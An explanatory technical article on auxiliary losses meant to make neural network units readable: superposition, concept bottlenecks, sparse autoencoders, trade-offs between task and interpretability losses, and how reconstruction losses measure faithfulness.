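# Auxiliary losses for interpretable representations: orthogonality, stability, reconstruction and their cost in task performance

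## Networks whose internal units are meant to be read

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Nobody assigns these intermediate numbers a meaning. Training settles on whatever values lead to good outputs, so the people who built the network usually cannot say what any one number stands for. Much interpretability research tries to work this out after training. Another approach adds extra terms, called auxiliary losses, to the quantity that training minimises, in the hope that a person will be able to read the internal numbers one at a time. It is then an open question whether such a term produces the property it is named after, and how much worse it makes the network at its ordinary task.

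### Vectors, directions and losses

A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the list of numbers the layer computes for that input. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number in that position is the neuron's activation. Even a small language model may have 512 neurons in a layer, but two are enough for an example. If a photograph produces the representation (3, 4) in a two-neuron layer, the first neuron has an activation of 3.

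A vector of length 1 describes a direction in the space of such lists. Reading a representation along a direction means taking their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The representation (3, 4) has the value 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 along (0.6, 0.8) and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 along (0.8, −0.6). A direction can therefore carry a quantity that no single neuron carries. A "unit" is any part of a representation that somebody means to read by itself, whether a neuron, a score for a named concept or a direction.

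The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, it is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1. For (3, 4) and (1, 0) it is 0.6. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are orthogonal (at right angles), it is 0. For vectors that point in opposite directions it is −1.

A training loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Suppose a network's last step multiplies the representation (1, 2) by the weights (0.5, 0.5) and adds the results to get 1.5. If the right answer is 2, the squared-error loss is 0.25. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, here (−1, −2), so raising either weight lowers the loss, and the second weight has twice the effect. Training moves the weights a little way against the gradient. Subtracting one tenth of the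 gradient changes the weights to (0.6, 0.7), which makes the output 0.6 + 1.4 = 2 and the loss zero. Language models use a different loss, the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token (the word or piece of a word) that actually came next. An auxiliary loss is multiplied by a number called the loss weight and added to the main loss, so its gradient affects the same parameters as the main loss's gradient.

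### Why a neuron seldom means one thing

Some neurons track a single property of the input, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network harder to read. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

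This has two causes, which people often confuse. One is that the task loss depends only on the output, and many different sets of internal units give exactly the same output. In the earlier example, the representation is (1, 2) and the weights are (0.6, 0.7). If the two neurons track wing colour and beak length, replacing them with their sum and difference gives (3, −1), and each new neuron tracks a mixture of wing and beak. With the weights changed to (0.65, −0.05), the output is still 1.95 + 0.05 = 2, and the two versions agree on every other input as well. Since the loss is identical, no gradient favours the readable version. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* for word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. Multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix, and the following weights by its inverse, leaves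 the model's behaviour unchanged.

Many layers do break this symmetry, because they apply an activation function to each neuron separately. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying the function separately makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, though Elhage and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee they will.

The other cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions. "Feature" here means roughly a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, a definition that Elhage and colleagues themselves call slightly circular. They studied superposition in toy networks trained to compress a list of synthetic features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it through a ReLU.

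The smallest case has two features and only one number to hold them. The first feature adds 1 to that number and the second subtracts 1. If only one feature is present, weights of (1, −1) followed by a ReLU recover it correctly. If both are present, they cancel and the network loses both. If each feature is independently on with probability p and otherwise off, sharing the number gives an average squared error of 2p², while giving the number to one feature and ignoring the other gives p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without. Elhage and colleagues used graded features of varying importance and found the same kind of abrupt switch between the two strategies in the networks they trained.

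With five features and two dimensions, the outcome again depends on how rare the features are. When all five are always present, the network gives orthogonal directions to the two most important and drops the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so when one feature is active, its neighbours also appear weakly active. A negative bias followed by the ReLU can filter out this interference.

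The mathematics shows where the pressure comes from. For a version of the toy network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as roughly

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the vector for feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum charges for every pair of vectors that are not orthogonal. So the linear network has an orthogonality penalty built into its own loss, and it never pays for it to store more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU removes part of the charge: when only one feature is active, a negative inner product does no harm, because the ReLU sets it to zero.

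Mixed-up axes can be turned so that each feature gets its own neuron without hurting task performance, as the wing-and-beak example shows. But undoing superposition by forcing the features of a crowded layer to be orthogonal means losing some of them or widening the layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from the toy results.

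Neither cause is a fault in the training, at least by the standard of the task loss. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs (2026) therefore argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that methods applied after training look for a structure that training did not create. Their remedy is to put the structure into the training objective.

### Concept bottleneck models

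The concept bottleneck model is the oldest widely used design for deep networks whose internal units are meant to be read. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network into two parts. An encoder g maps the input x to a short list of scores, one for each concept that people have named in advance, and a predictor f computes the output f(g(x)) from those scores alone.

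*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, gives the example of a network that classifies rooms. It scores a picture 0.6 for brightness and 0.8 for being indoors, and predicts "living room" from such scores. If it also scores the picture 0.8 for "bed" when there is no bed, a user can set that score to 0 and rerun the predictor, which corrects the output without retraining.

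Two losses train such a network. The task loss compares the output with the right answer, as in any network. The concept loss compares each score with a human label. In the bedless room, a score of 0.8 for "bed" costs −ln(0.2), or about 1.61, under cross-entropy; a score of 0.1 would cost about 0.11. Koh and colleagues combine the two losses in three ways:

- Independent training fits the predictor to the true concept labels and the encoder separately.
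- Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the predictor to the encoder's scores.
- Joint training fits both at once, on the task loss plus the weighted concept loss.

Only joint training lets the task loss change the concept scores. This helps accuracy, but it is also one way that leakage can arise, where a score contains information beyond the concept it is named after.

Koh and colleagues tested whether networks learn the concepts without the extra labels. They used two datasets: 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, and 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical measurements. They trained networks on the task alone, then fitted linear probes, which are simple linear models that predict each concept from the activations. The probes got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. On the X-rays, the typical error was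 0.68, compared with 0.53. In the bird dataset, all birds of a species share the same attribute labels, so a network that identifies the species correctly has enough information to determine every attribute. The ordinary network usually did identify the species correctly, so the information was presumably there in some form, but the linear probes could not recover all of it.

The same comparison included self-explaining neural networks, whose units are trained under diversity and smoothness constraints instead of with concept labels. Linear probes on these networks did about as badly on the X-rays, again with an error of 0.68. This result covers only one design and one dataset, but it is a first sign that general-purpose constraints on the units do not necessarily produce the concepts a radiologist would look for.

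### Sparse autoencoders

Concept labels are expensive, and for a language model nobody has a complete list of what to label. A sparse autoencoder does not need labels. It takes the representations that a trained model computes at one layer and learns to rewrite each as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to a latent, which has an activation (how strongly it is present in a given input) and a decoder direction (what it contributes to the sum).

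In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder computes the activations z from the representation x, and the decoder rebuilds it as x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is an L1 penalty on the activations zᵢ, meant to keep most of them at zero.

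A small example shows why the L1 penalty matters. Let x be (3, 4), ignore the biases, and let the autoencoder have three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both rebuild x exactly, so the reconstruction loss is zero for both. The L1 penalty is lower for the second set, which uses a single latent, because its activations add up to 5 rather than 7. But the penalty also shrinks that latent's activation, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is lowest at 4.95 instead of 5. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. If the encoder simply takes inner products, the activations before selection are 3, 4 and 5, so TopK with k = 1 keeps the 5 and rebuilds x exactly.

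The learned feature sets are much larger than the layers they describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Size and good reconstruction do not prove that the latents are the model's own features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible representation, but would reveal no structure.

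The two designs also differ in what "task cost" means, and comparisons that ignore this difference go wrong. A concept bottleneck model does the task itself, so if its losses make it less accurate, everyone who uses it gets worse answers. In the bird experiment, the ordinary network of Koh and colleagues misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, the joint bottleneck 19.9% and the sequential one 24.3%. On the X-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary network, perhaps because radiologists use those same ten measurements to assign the grade.

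A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained on the activations of a finished network, whose weights stay frozen, so an auxiliary loss added to the autoencoder cannot make the language model worse. It can make the reconstruction worse, which researchers assess by running the language model with the reconstruction x̂ in place of the original activation x and measuring how much its predictions worsen. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy, rose from 25 to 40, an increase of about 0.47 in cross-entropy.

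Many papers report this damage as a fraction of "loss recovered". *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes it by running the model a third time, with zeros in place of the representation:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstruction no better than zeros scores 0. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale, because feeding zeros to the rest of the model wrecks its predictions. The GPT-4 autoencoder of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, the model's loss matched that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This drop in performance is a measure of how much of what the model uses is missing from the latents. It doesn't affect people who use GPT-4, because the autoencoder is only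 used to study the model.

### Distinct, stable, faithful

Researchers who train units to be readable mostly want them to be distinct, stable and faithful, and each property has a customary loss term. Units are distinct when they do not duplicate one another, and the usual term is an orthogonality loss, which pushes cosine similarities towards zero. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) uses this loss in its concept models. Units are stable when they change little under a small change to the input, the random seed or the training step, and the usual term is a smoothness or consistency loss that penalises the change. Units are faithful when the ones an explanation names are the ones that produce the output, and the term most often used for this is the reconstruction loss.

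## When one loss costs another

Orthogonality, smoothness and reconstruction terms all enter training through the same weighted sum:

L = L_task + Σᵢ λᵢ Lᵢ

Training lowers the total loss, so it can end with a worse task loss if the auxiliary losses fall by enough to make up for it. How much worse depends on the weight on each loss and on whether the losses pull the same parameters in different directions, which they often do not.

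### A trade-off with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ. Its task loss is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, and its auxiliary loss is θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. If the auxiliary loss has weight λ, the total loss is lowest where its slope is zero, so 2(θ − 1) + 2λθ = 0 and θ = 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | θ | Auxiliary loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.008 |
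| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.83 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the auxiliary loss by 0.17 and adds 0.008 to the task loss. Raising it from 1 to 10 lowers the auxiliary loss by 0.24 and adds 0.58. In general, at the solution for a given λ, a further small reduction in the auxiliary loss raises the task loss by λ times that amount.

At the minimum of a smooth task loss the slope is zero, so a small step away raises that loss in proportion to the square of the step, while the auxiliary loss usually falls in proportion to the step itself. As in this example, almost any pair of smooth losses will therefore show a real improvement in the auxiliary loss with a negligible rise in the task loss if λ is small enough. A paper that reports one such point gives little evidence of how much a strong version of the property would reduce task performance.

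Every θ from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, which means that no other value lowers one loss without raising the other. θ = 1.2 is not Pareto optimal, because moving to 1 lowers both losses. The Pareto front is the set of loss pairs at the Pareto optimal solutions, and here it is the curve √L_task + √L_aux = 1.

Another way to pose the problem is to minimize the task loss while requiring the auxiliary loss to be at most ε. With ε = 0.25, the solution is θ = 0.5, the same as with λ = 1. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain when the two versions agree. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between two points on the curve never dips below it), then for each constrained solution there is a weight λ that gives the same solution.

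Nobody knows the right penalty weight λ in advance, and its effect depends on how the penalty is calculated. If a designer averages a penalty over 100 neurons instead of summing it, the same λ makes the penalty 100 times weaker. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a network's weights must be zero, and finding a λ that came within one percentage point of that target took seven full training runs.

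### Solutions that no weight reaches

Because neural network losses are not convex, a weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto front. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a task loss of cos x and an auxiliary loss of sin x, for x between 0 and π/2. The possible loss pairs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, and every point on it is Pareto optimal. If the auxiliary loss may be at most 0.8, the best solution has a task loss of 0.6.

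No weight λ puts the minimum between x = 0 and x = π/2. With λ = 0.9, the total is 1 at x = 0, 0.9 at x = π/2, and above 0.9 everywhere in between, so the minimum is at x = π/2, just as it would be without the auxiliary loss. With λ = 1.1, the minimum jumps to x = 0, where the auxiliary loss is zero and the task loss is 1. Geometrically, minimising a weighted sum slides a straight line towards the origin and stops at the last point of the front that it touches, which is never on a part that bulges outwards. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) makes the same point about networks with several tasks, where weighted sums find only the convex part of the front.

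*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves that weighted sums can miss balanced solutions even in a very simple network, with one shared linear layer and a linear output for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many neurons as there are tasks, every task can reach its own best loss at once, so the Pareto front is a single point. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for the neurons, and weighted sums generally miss some of the balanced solutions. In an experiment with one shared neuron and three robot-arm prediction tasks, nearly all the solutions from 100,000 random weightings favoured one or two tasks, while a different optimiser found balanced ones.

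Crowding also produces superposition, so this result is relevant to readable units, but only by analogy. A wider layer has more room for a second prediction task, but widening it does not necessarily satisfy a penalty on the representation itself.

One way to reach the missing solutions is to set the target ε directly and let the weight λ adjust. After each training step, a Lagrangian method raises λ if the auxiliary loss is above ε and lowers it, never below zero, if the loss is below ε. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target, and the closest gave 74% accuracy. The Lagrangian method hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid, with 84% accuracy. They concede that a finer search might well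 have found a suitable fixed weight. Their method also needs extra damping to converge in the cosine example.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) write interpretability requirements as constraints of this kind. One requires the output to stay the same whenever the concepts do. In their controlled experiments, requirements built into the architecture held everywhere, while those imposed through the loss held only approximately, and only on data like the training data.

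For most auxiliary losses, though, a fixed weight is a reasonable choice. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements but accept penalties for soft preferences and for proxies with no clear threshold. Auxiliary losses rarely come with a clear threshold ε. For example, nobody can say what cosine similarity makes two units distinct enough.

### Properties that cost nothing

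Some auxiliary losses can fall without affecting the task. For example, a two-neuron layer h might feed a linear layer with weights w, giving the output w · h. If w is (1, 2) and two inputs have the representations (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the outputs are 11 and 2. An L1 penalty, |h₁| + |h₂|, is 7 for each input.

Rotating the layer so that (3, 4) becomes (5, 0) also turns (−4, 3) into (0, 5). Refitting the linear layer then gives the weights (2.2, 0.4). The outputs are still 11 and 2, but the penalty falls to 5, and each input activates a single neuron. The task loss does not change along this rotation, so its gradient does not oppose it. A penalty weight of 0.001 therefore leads to the same orientation as a penalty weight of 1, only more slowly.

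As in the wing-and-beak example, the rotation doesn't reduce task performance only because there is no activation function between the layer and the weights that undo it.

Flat directions also allow a loss term to fall without producing the property it is named after. Dividing the activations (3, 4) by ten and multiplying the original weights by ten keeps the output at 11 and cuts the penalty from 7 to 0.7, but the ratio between the two activations stays the same. The penalty doesn't measure sparsity unless the designer also fixes the scale of the vectors.

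### Conflicting gradients

Two losses conflict at a given point in training when their gradients have negative cosine similarity. A step that lowers one loss then tends to raise the other. Suppose the task gradient is (2, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is (−1, 1), with a cosine similarity of about −0.71. Their sum, (1, 1), is orthogonal to the auxiliary gradient, so a small step in the opposite direction to the sum lowers the task loss but leaves the auxiliary loss almost unchanged.

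Between 2018 and 2022, researchers who trained networks on several tasks proposed many ways to resolve such conflicts. The Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. In this example, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, which give the vector (0.2, 0.6). A step against this vector lowers both losses at the same rate. PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The task gradient becomes (1, 1) and the auxiliary gradient becomes (0, 1). A step against their sum, (1, 2), also lowers both losses.

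These methods help only while some step would improve both losses. In the one-parameter example, the gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between 0 and 1, so both methods give a step of zero, and a model that starts at θ = 0.9 or θ = 0.2 stays there. Such conflict at the end of training is expected when the solution is Pareto optimal. The trade-off remains, but the starting point, rather than λ, determines where on the Pareto front the model ends up.

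Two large comparisons in 2022 found little practical benefit from the specialised optimisers. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them with a plain unweighted sum of the losses, trained with the usual regularisation against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. No specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum, and the analysis suggests that some of the earlier gains came from the optimisers themselves acting as regularisers.

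In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) traced the front directly. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, varying each language's share of the mixture from 10% to 90%, and then trained the same model with five specialised methods. All five produced results on the front already found with plain weighted sums. In most runs, the weights that the methods were supposed to adapt barely changed.

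The specialised methods were also slow, because computing a separate gradient for each task cut training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Xin and colleagues could train a model four times as deep at roughly that lower speed with a plain weighted sum, and the deeper model moved the whole trade-off front towards lower loss on both languages.

More recent work has not settled whether specialised optimisers beat weighted sums, partly because "weighted sum" covers both tuned and untuned weights. *AutoScale* (2025) cites many studies in which weighted sums equal or beat the specialised optimisers, and treats the effort of finding good weights as the remaining problem. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that equal weights can leave some tasks performing poorly. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning*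 (2026) argues that simply adding the losses is not enough when their gradients differ greatly in size. These claims are compatible because a weighted sum is a strong baseline when its weights are tuned but may not be otherwise. The gap in computation between the two approaches has also narrowed, as *Feed m Birds with One Scone* (2026) describes FAMO, an approximate balancing method that needs only one backward pass per step.

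This evidence concerns prediction tasks, where people want a lower loss for its own sake. A readability term is only a proxy for how readable the units are, so a better optimiser may lower it without making the units any easier to read.

### Blocking a gradient

A designer can also prevent a conflict by restricting which parameters each loss can change. Gradient detachment, or stop-gradient, passes a value forward through the network but treats it as a constant during backpropagation, so the loss cannot change anything that produced the value.

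A model can add a readable part, computed from concepts, to a residual part that may use anything in the input. If the right answer is 10 and the readable part outputs 2 while the residual outputs 8, the total is already correct. Under joint training, the readable part then receives no gradient and stays at 2, even if the concepts could support a prediction of 6.

Barbiero and colleagues avoid this by training the readable part on its own error and the residual on the error of the sum, with the readable part detached. The readable part then moves to 6 and the residual learns the remaining 4. Switching off the residual after training leaves the same readable model that training the readable part alone would have produced.

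Detachment prevents the parts of a model from adjusting to each other. For example, sequential training of a concept bottleneck keeps the task loss away from the encoder, and on the bird photographs it was less accurate than joint training. Detachment can also keep the auxiliary loss away from the main network, as when a sparse autoencoder is fitted to a frozen language model. The auxiliary loss then cannot harm the task, but it cannot make the main network more readable either.

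### Must interpretability cost performance?

The claim that readable networks must perform worse rests on four premises:

1. Adding a term cannot lower the best task loss that the network could reach in training.
2. Training gets close to that best loss.
3. A lower training loss means better performance on new data.
4. The wanted property conflicts with what the task needs.

By definition, an auxiliary loss cannot lower the best attainable task loss, because it changes which solution training favors without creating new ones. But it need not raise that loss, as the rotated layer showed. The premise also assumes that the network stays the same. Designers often add parts along with the auxiliary loss, such as a concept layer or a residual, and the larger network may have a lower best task loss. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that the comparison should then be with an ordinary network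 of the same size.

Training often does not get close to the best loss. Language model training usually stops when the computing budget runs out, well before the loss has stopped falling. An auxiliary loss that gives early layers a useful signal could speed up training and lower the final task loss. But better tuning of the ordinary network might achieve the same. Xin and colleagues found that several published gains from specialised optimisers disappeared once they had tuned the baseline properly.

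An auxiliary term can act as a regulariser, improving performance on new data even as it raises the training loss. In the one-parameter example, noise in the training data might put the minimum at 1 when the true best value is 0.8. The loss on new data is then (θ − 0.8)², which is 0.04 without the auxiliary term. With λ = 0.25, θ is exactly 0.8 and the loss on new data is zero, although the training loss has risen to 0.04. With λ = 1, the loss on new data is 0.09, which is worse than with no auxiliary term.

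Xin and colleagues found something similar in translation. They combined French, which had about 41 million training examples, with Romanian, which had about 610,000. The training losses formed a clear trade-off front, on which one language improved only if the other got worse. On held-out text the trade-off disappeared, and a mixture of about 30% to 70% gave the best result for both languages.

This objection is weaker when data is plentiful. For French and Chinese, which both have tens of millions of examples, training and held-out losses were close. Where regularisation helps, ordinary methods such as dropout may provide the same benefit, so a gain over a badly regularised network does not show that readability caused it.

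The best-known objection to the premise that the property conflicts with the task comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She relies on the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose loss is within some small ε of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman had earlier taken the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

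She argues that finite, noisy data usually allow many quite different models to predict about equally well. If the set of these models is large and varied, it probably contains one that people can understand. Choosing that model raises the task loss by at most ε. In the one-parameter example, the set for ε = 0.01 includes every θ from 0.9 to 1.1, so the auxiliary loss can fall from 1 to 0.81.

The weak step in Rudin's argument is the inference that a large Rashomon set contains a readable model. A toy network that stores five features in two dimensions as a pentagon has an infinite Rashomon set, because every rotation of the pentagon has the same loss if the output weights are rotated to match. None of these rotations makes the five directions orthogonal, since a plane has room for only two orthogonal directions. Even where a readable model exists, training still has to find it. The argument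 is most convincing for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of previous convictions, whereas for text and images someone first has to obtain meaningful columns.

The strongest support for the premise comes from information theory. Barbiero and colleagues note that concepts computed from a representation cannot contain more information about the answer than the representation does. If two bird species share every attribute on the list, a predictor given only those attributes must make the same prediction for both, whatever the value of λ.

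Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless call the trade-off "an artefact of model design" because a detached residual can supply whatever the concepts lack. They tested this on small language models trained on simple stories with 623 concepts. The model restricted to concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and their own version had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models.

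However, switching off that residual returned perplexity to roughly the level of the concepts-only model. Much of the recovered performance therefore depends on values that don't correspond to named concepts. Changing a concept had about the same effect on the output whether the residual was on or off, so the concepts remained useful for control. Debot and Marra (2025) describe the same tension in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, where a model becomes more accurate but less interpretable the more it uses such a channel.

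Madsen and colleagues also reject the idea that interpretability is a tax on capability. They still accept some loss in performance, but claim it is "a small, fixed scaling offset" that does not grow as models get larger.

The general argument is therefore not a proof. It is strong when the concepts leave out something the task needs or when a layer has more features than dimensions, but it is weak when the units can be arranged in many equivalent ways and the loss only selects among them. Experiments are needed to determine which case applies to a given loss term.

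### What an experiment has to show

One run with the auxiliary loss and one without give only two points, too few to draw a front. The experiment should vary λ over several orders of magnitude, include zero, and report the task result and the property separately at each value. Averaging the two into one score hides the trade-off. In the translation experiments, the ranking of the specialised optimisers changed with how much each language counted in the average. If the results jump between extremes as λ changes, part of the front may be unreachable with any λ, and setting a target for the auxiliary loss would be a better way to explore it.

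Each setting also needs several random seeds. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With three seeds per setting, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so an apparent drop of 0.3 points could easily be chance. Eight seeds per setting would bring the standard error down to 0.15 points.

Running several seeds is not enough, because changing λ also changes the size of the gradients and therefore the best learning rate. Xin and colleagues simulated the common practice of trying just three learning rates, each ten times the last. The standard deviation of the best result was six to seven times as large when they shifted this grid as when they changed the seed. An experimenter who tunes the new method but reuses old settings for the baseline can create an apparent gain, or hide a drop in performance, of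 that size.

Equal compute matters for the same reason. An auxiliary loss may need extra passes through the network, extra parameters or extra labels, and the ordinary network should get the same budget. Matching the number of training steps is not enough if the auxiliary loss makes each step take twice as long. The deeper translation models show how much a baseline can gain when it gets as much time as a slower method.

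The property an auxiliary loss is meant to produce must be measured by something other than that loss. Shrinking a representation tenfold cuts its L1 penalty tenfold without making any unit easier to read, and a graph of that penalty against task loss would show a large improvement with no rise in task loss. An independent test could ask people to predict when a unit will be active, or change the unit and check whether the output responds as the unit's name implies. Scores designed to measure interpretability need the same care. Debot and Marra measure how often a model's prediction stays the same without its unnamed channel, and they also offer a training term that penalises changes in the prediction. If a model was trained with that term, a good score shows that the training worked, but another test is needed to show that the model has become easier to understand.

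## Reconstruction and faithfulness

Designers use a reconstruction loss to make units faithful, reasoning that if the units can rebuild a target, they cannot have left out much that matters. Whether this is true depends on the target. Researchers have used four targets: the network's input, the activations of one layer, the network's output, and the part of a representation that named concepts do not capture.

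### What the loss rebuilds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, rebuild the input. Their image classifier compares each picture with a small set of learned prototypes. An encoder E turns the picture u into a vector, and the classifier uses only the distances from that vector to the prototypes. A decoder D turns vectors back into pictures so that people can look at the prototypes. The reconstruction loss is

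‖u − D(E(u))‖²

A low reconstruction loss means that the vector contains enough information to redraw the picture, but the classifier may not use that information. For example, the decoder needs the slant of a handwritten 7 to redraw it, while the classifier may give the slant no weight. A low loss also doesn't guarantee that a prototype will decode to a recognizable picture, because the decoder is trained only on encodings of real pictures and a prototype may lie far from all of them. Li and colleagues therefore added another loss that pulls each prototype towards the encoding of some training picture.

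A sparse autoencoder uses its latents to compute a reconstruction x̂ of a layer's activations x, and the loss ‖x − x̂‖² measures the error. A low loss shows that a sum of a few learned directions is close to x on the test data, but not which parts of x the later layers use.

An end-to-end sparse autoencoder, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the same architecture but aims at the network's output. Let p(x) be the next-token probabilities that the language model computes from x, and p(x̂) those it computes when x̂ takes the place of x. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

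KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̂))

A low value proves that the reconstruction preserves the output, but not that the network reaches it in the same way. For example, if the next step adds up the entries of the representation, (3, 4) and (7, 0) both give 7, although their cosine similarity is only 0.6. Braun and colleagues also trained a version with extra loss terms for the activations of later layers, which penalize reaching the same output through different activations.

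The last target comes up in models that have some named concepts and some unnamed units. If concept k has the score cₖ and the direction vₖ, the named part of the representation is Σ cₖvₖ. The unnamed units supply a vector r̂ to cover the rest, with the loss

‖(x − Σ cₖvₖ) − r̂‖²

Steerling-8B, the language model from Madsen and colleagues, has a reconstruction loss for a representation x that is split into named concepts and unnamed units. A low loss shows that the two parts add up to roughly x, but not that the named concepts contribute anything. For example, if x is (3, 4) and every concept score is zero, the loss is still zero when the unnamed units output (3, 4).

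### A latent that rebuilds but does nothing

Reconstruction loss can penalise removing a latent that has no effect on the output more than removing one that determines it. Suppose a layer computes (3, 4) and the next step takes its dot product with the weights (1, 0), giving 3. An autoencoder with latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds the layer exactly, with activations of 3 and 4. Removing the second latent raises the squared reconstruction error from 0 to 16 but leaves the output at 3. Removing the first raises the error only to 9, but the output falls to 0.

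*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) instead ranks latents by their estimated effect on the language model's loss. A latent's score is the absolute value of the product of its activation and the slope of the next-token loss along its decoder direction. In the small example, if the correct output is 2 and the loss is the squared error, the gradient at (3, 4) is (2, 0), so the first latent scores 6 and the second scores 0.

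They used the score to look for a reusable core of latents in layer 12 of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. After each training run, they kept the smallest set of candidates that made up 90% of the total score, froze those latents' encoder directions, and retrained everything else from scratch. After seven rounds, 197 of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 latents had survived the last two selections. The candidates came only from the smallest nested part of the dictionary, so this doesn't mean that the other latents are unused.

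The score is also only a local estimate. If the correct output in the example were 3, the gradient and both scores would be zero, yet removing the first latent would still ruin the output. Removing a latent and rerunning the model is more reliable but much slower for a large dictionary.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

Replacing x with x̂ in the language model, as Cunningham and colleagues did with Pythia-70M, tests all the latents at once. It can distinguish between reconstructions that have the same squared error. For example, with the same weights of (1, 0), the reconstructions (3, 2) and (1, 4) are equally far from (3, 4), but the first gives the correct output of 3 and the second gives 1.

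The resulting rise in cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives that token a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives 0.4 and 0.1. If the spliced model swaps the probabilities of the two alternatives, the cross-entropy remains 0.69, while the KL divergence is 0.42. The KL divergence is therefore the better measure of whether the latents preserve the model's behavior, including its mistakes.

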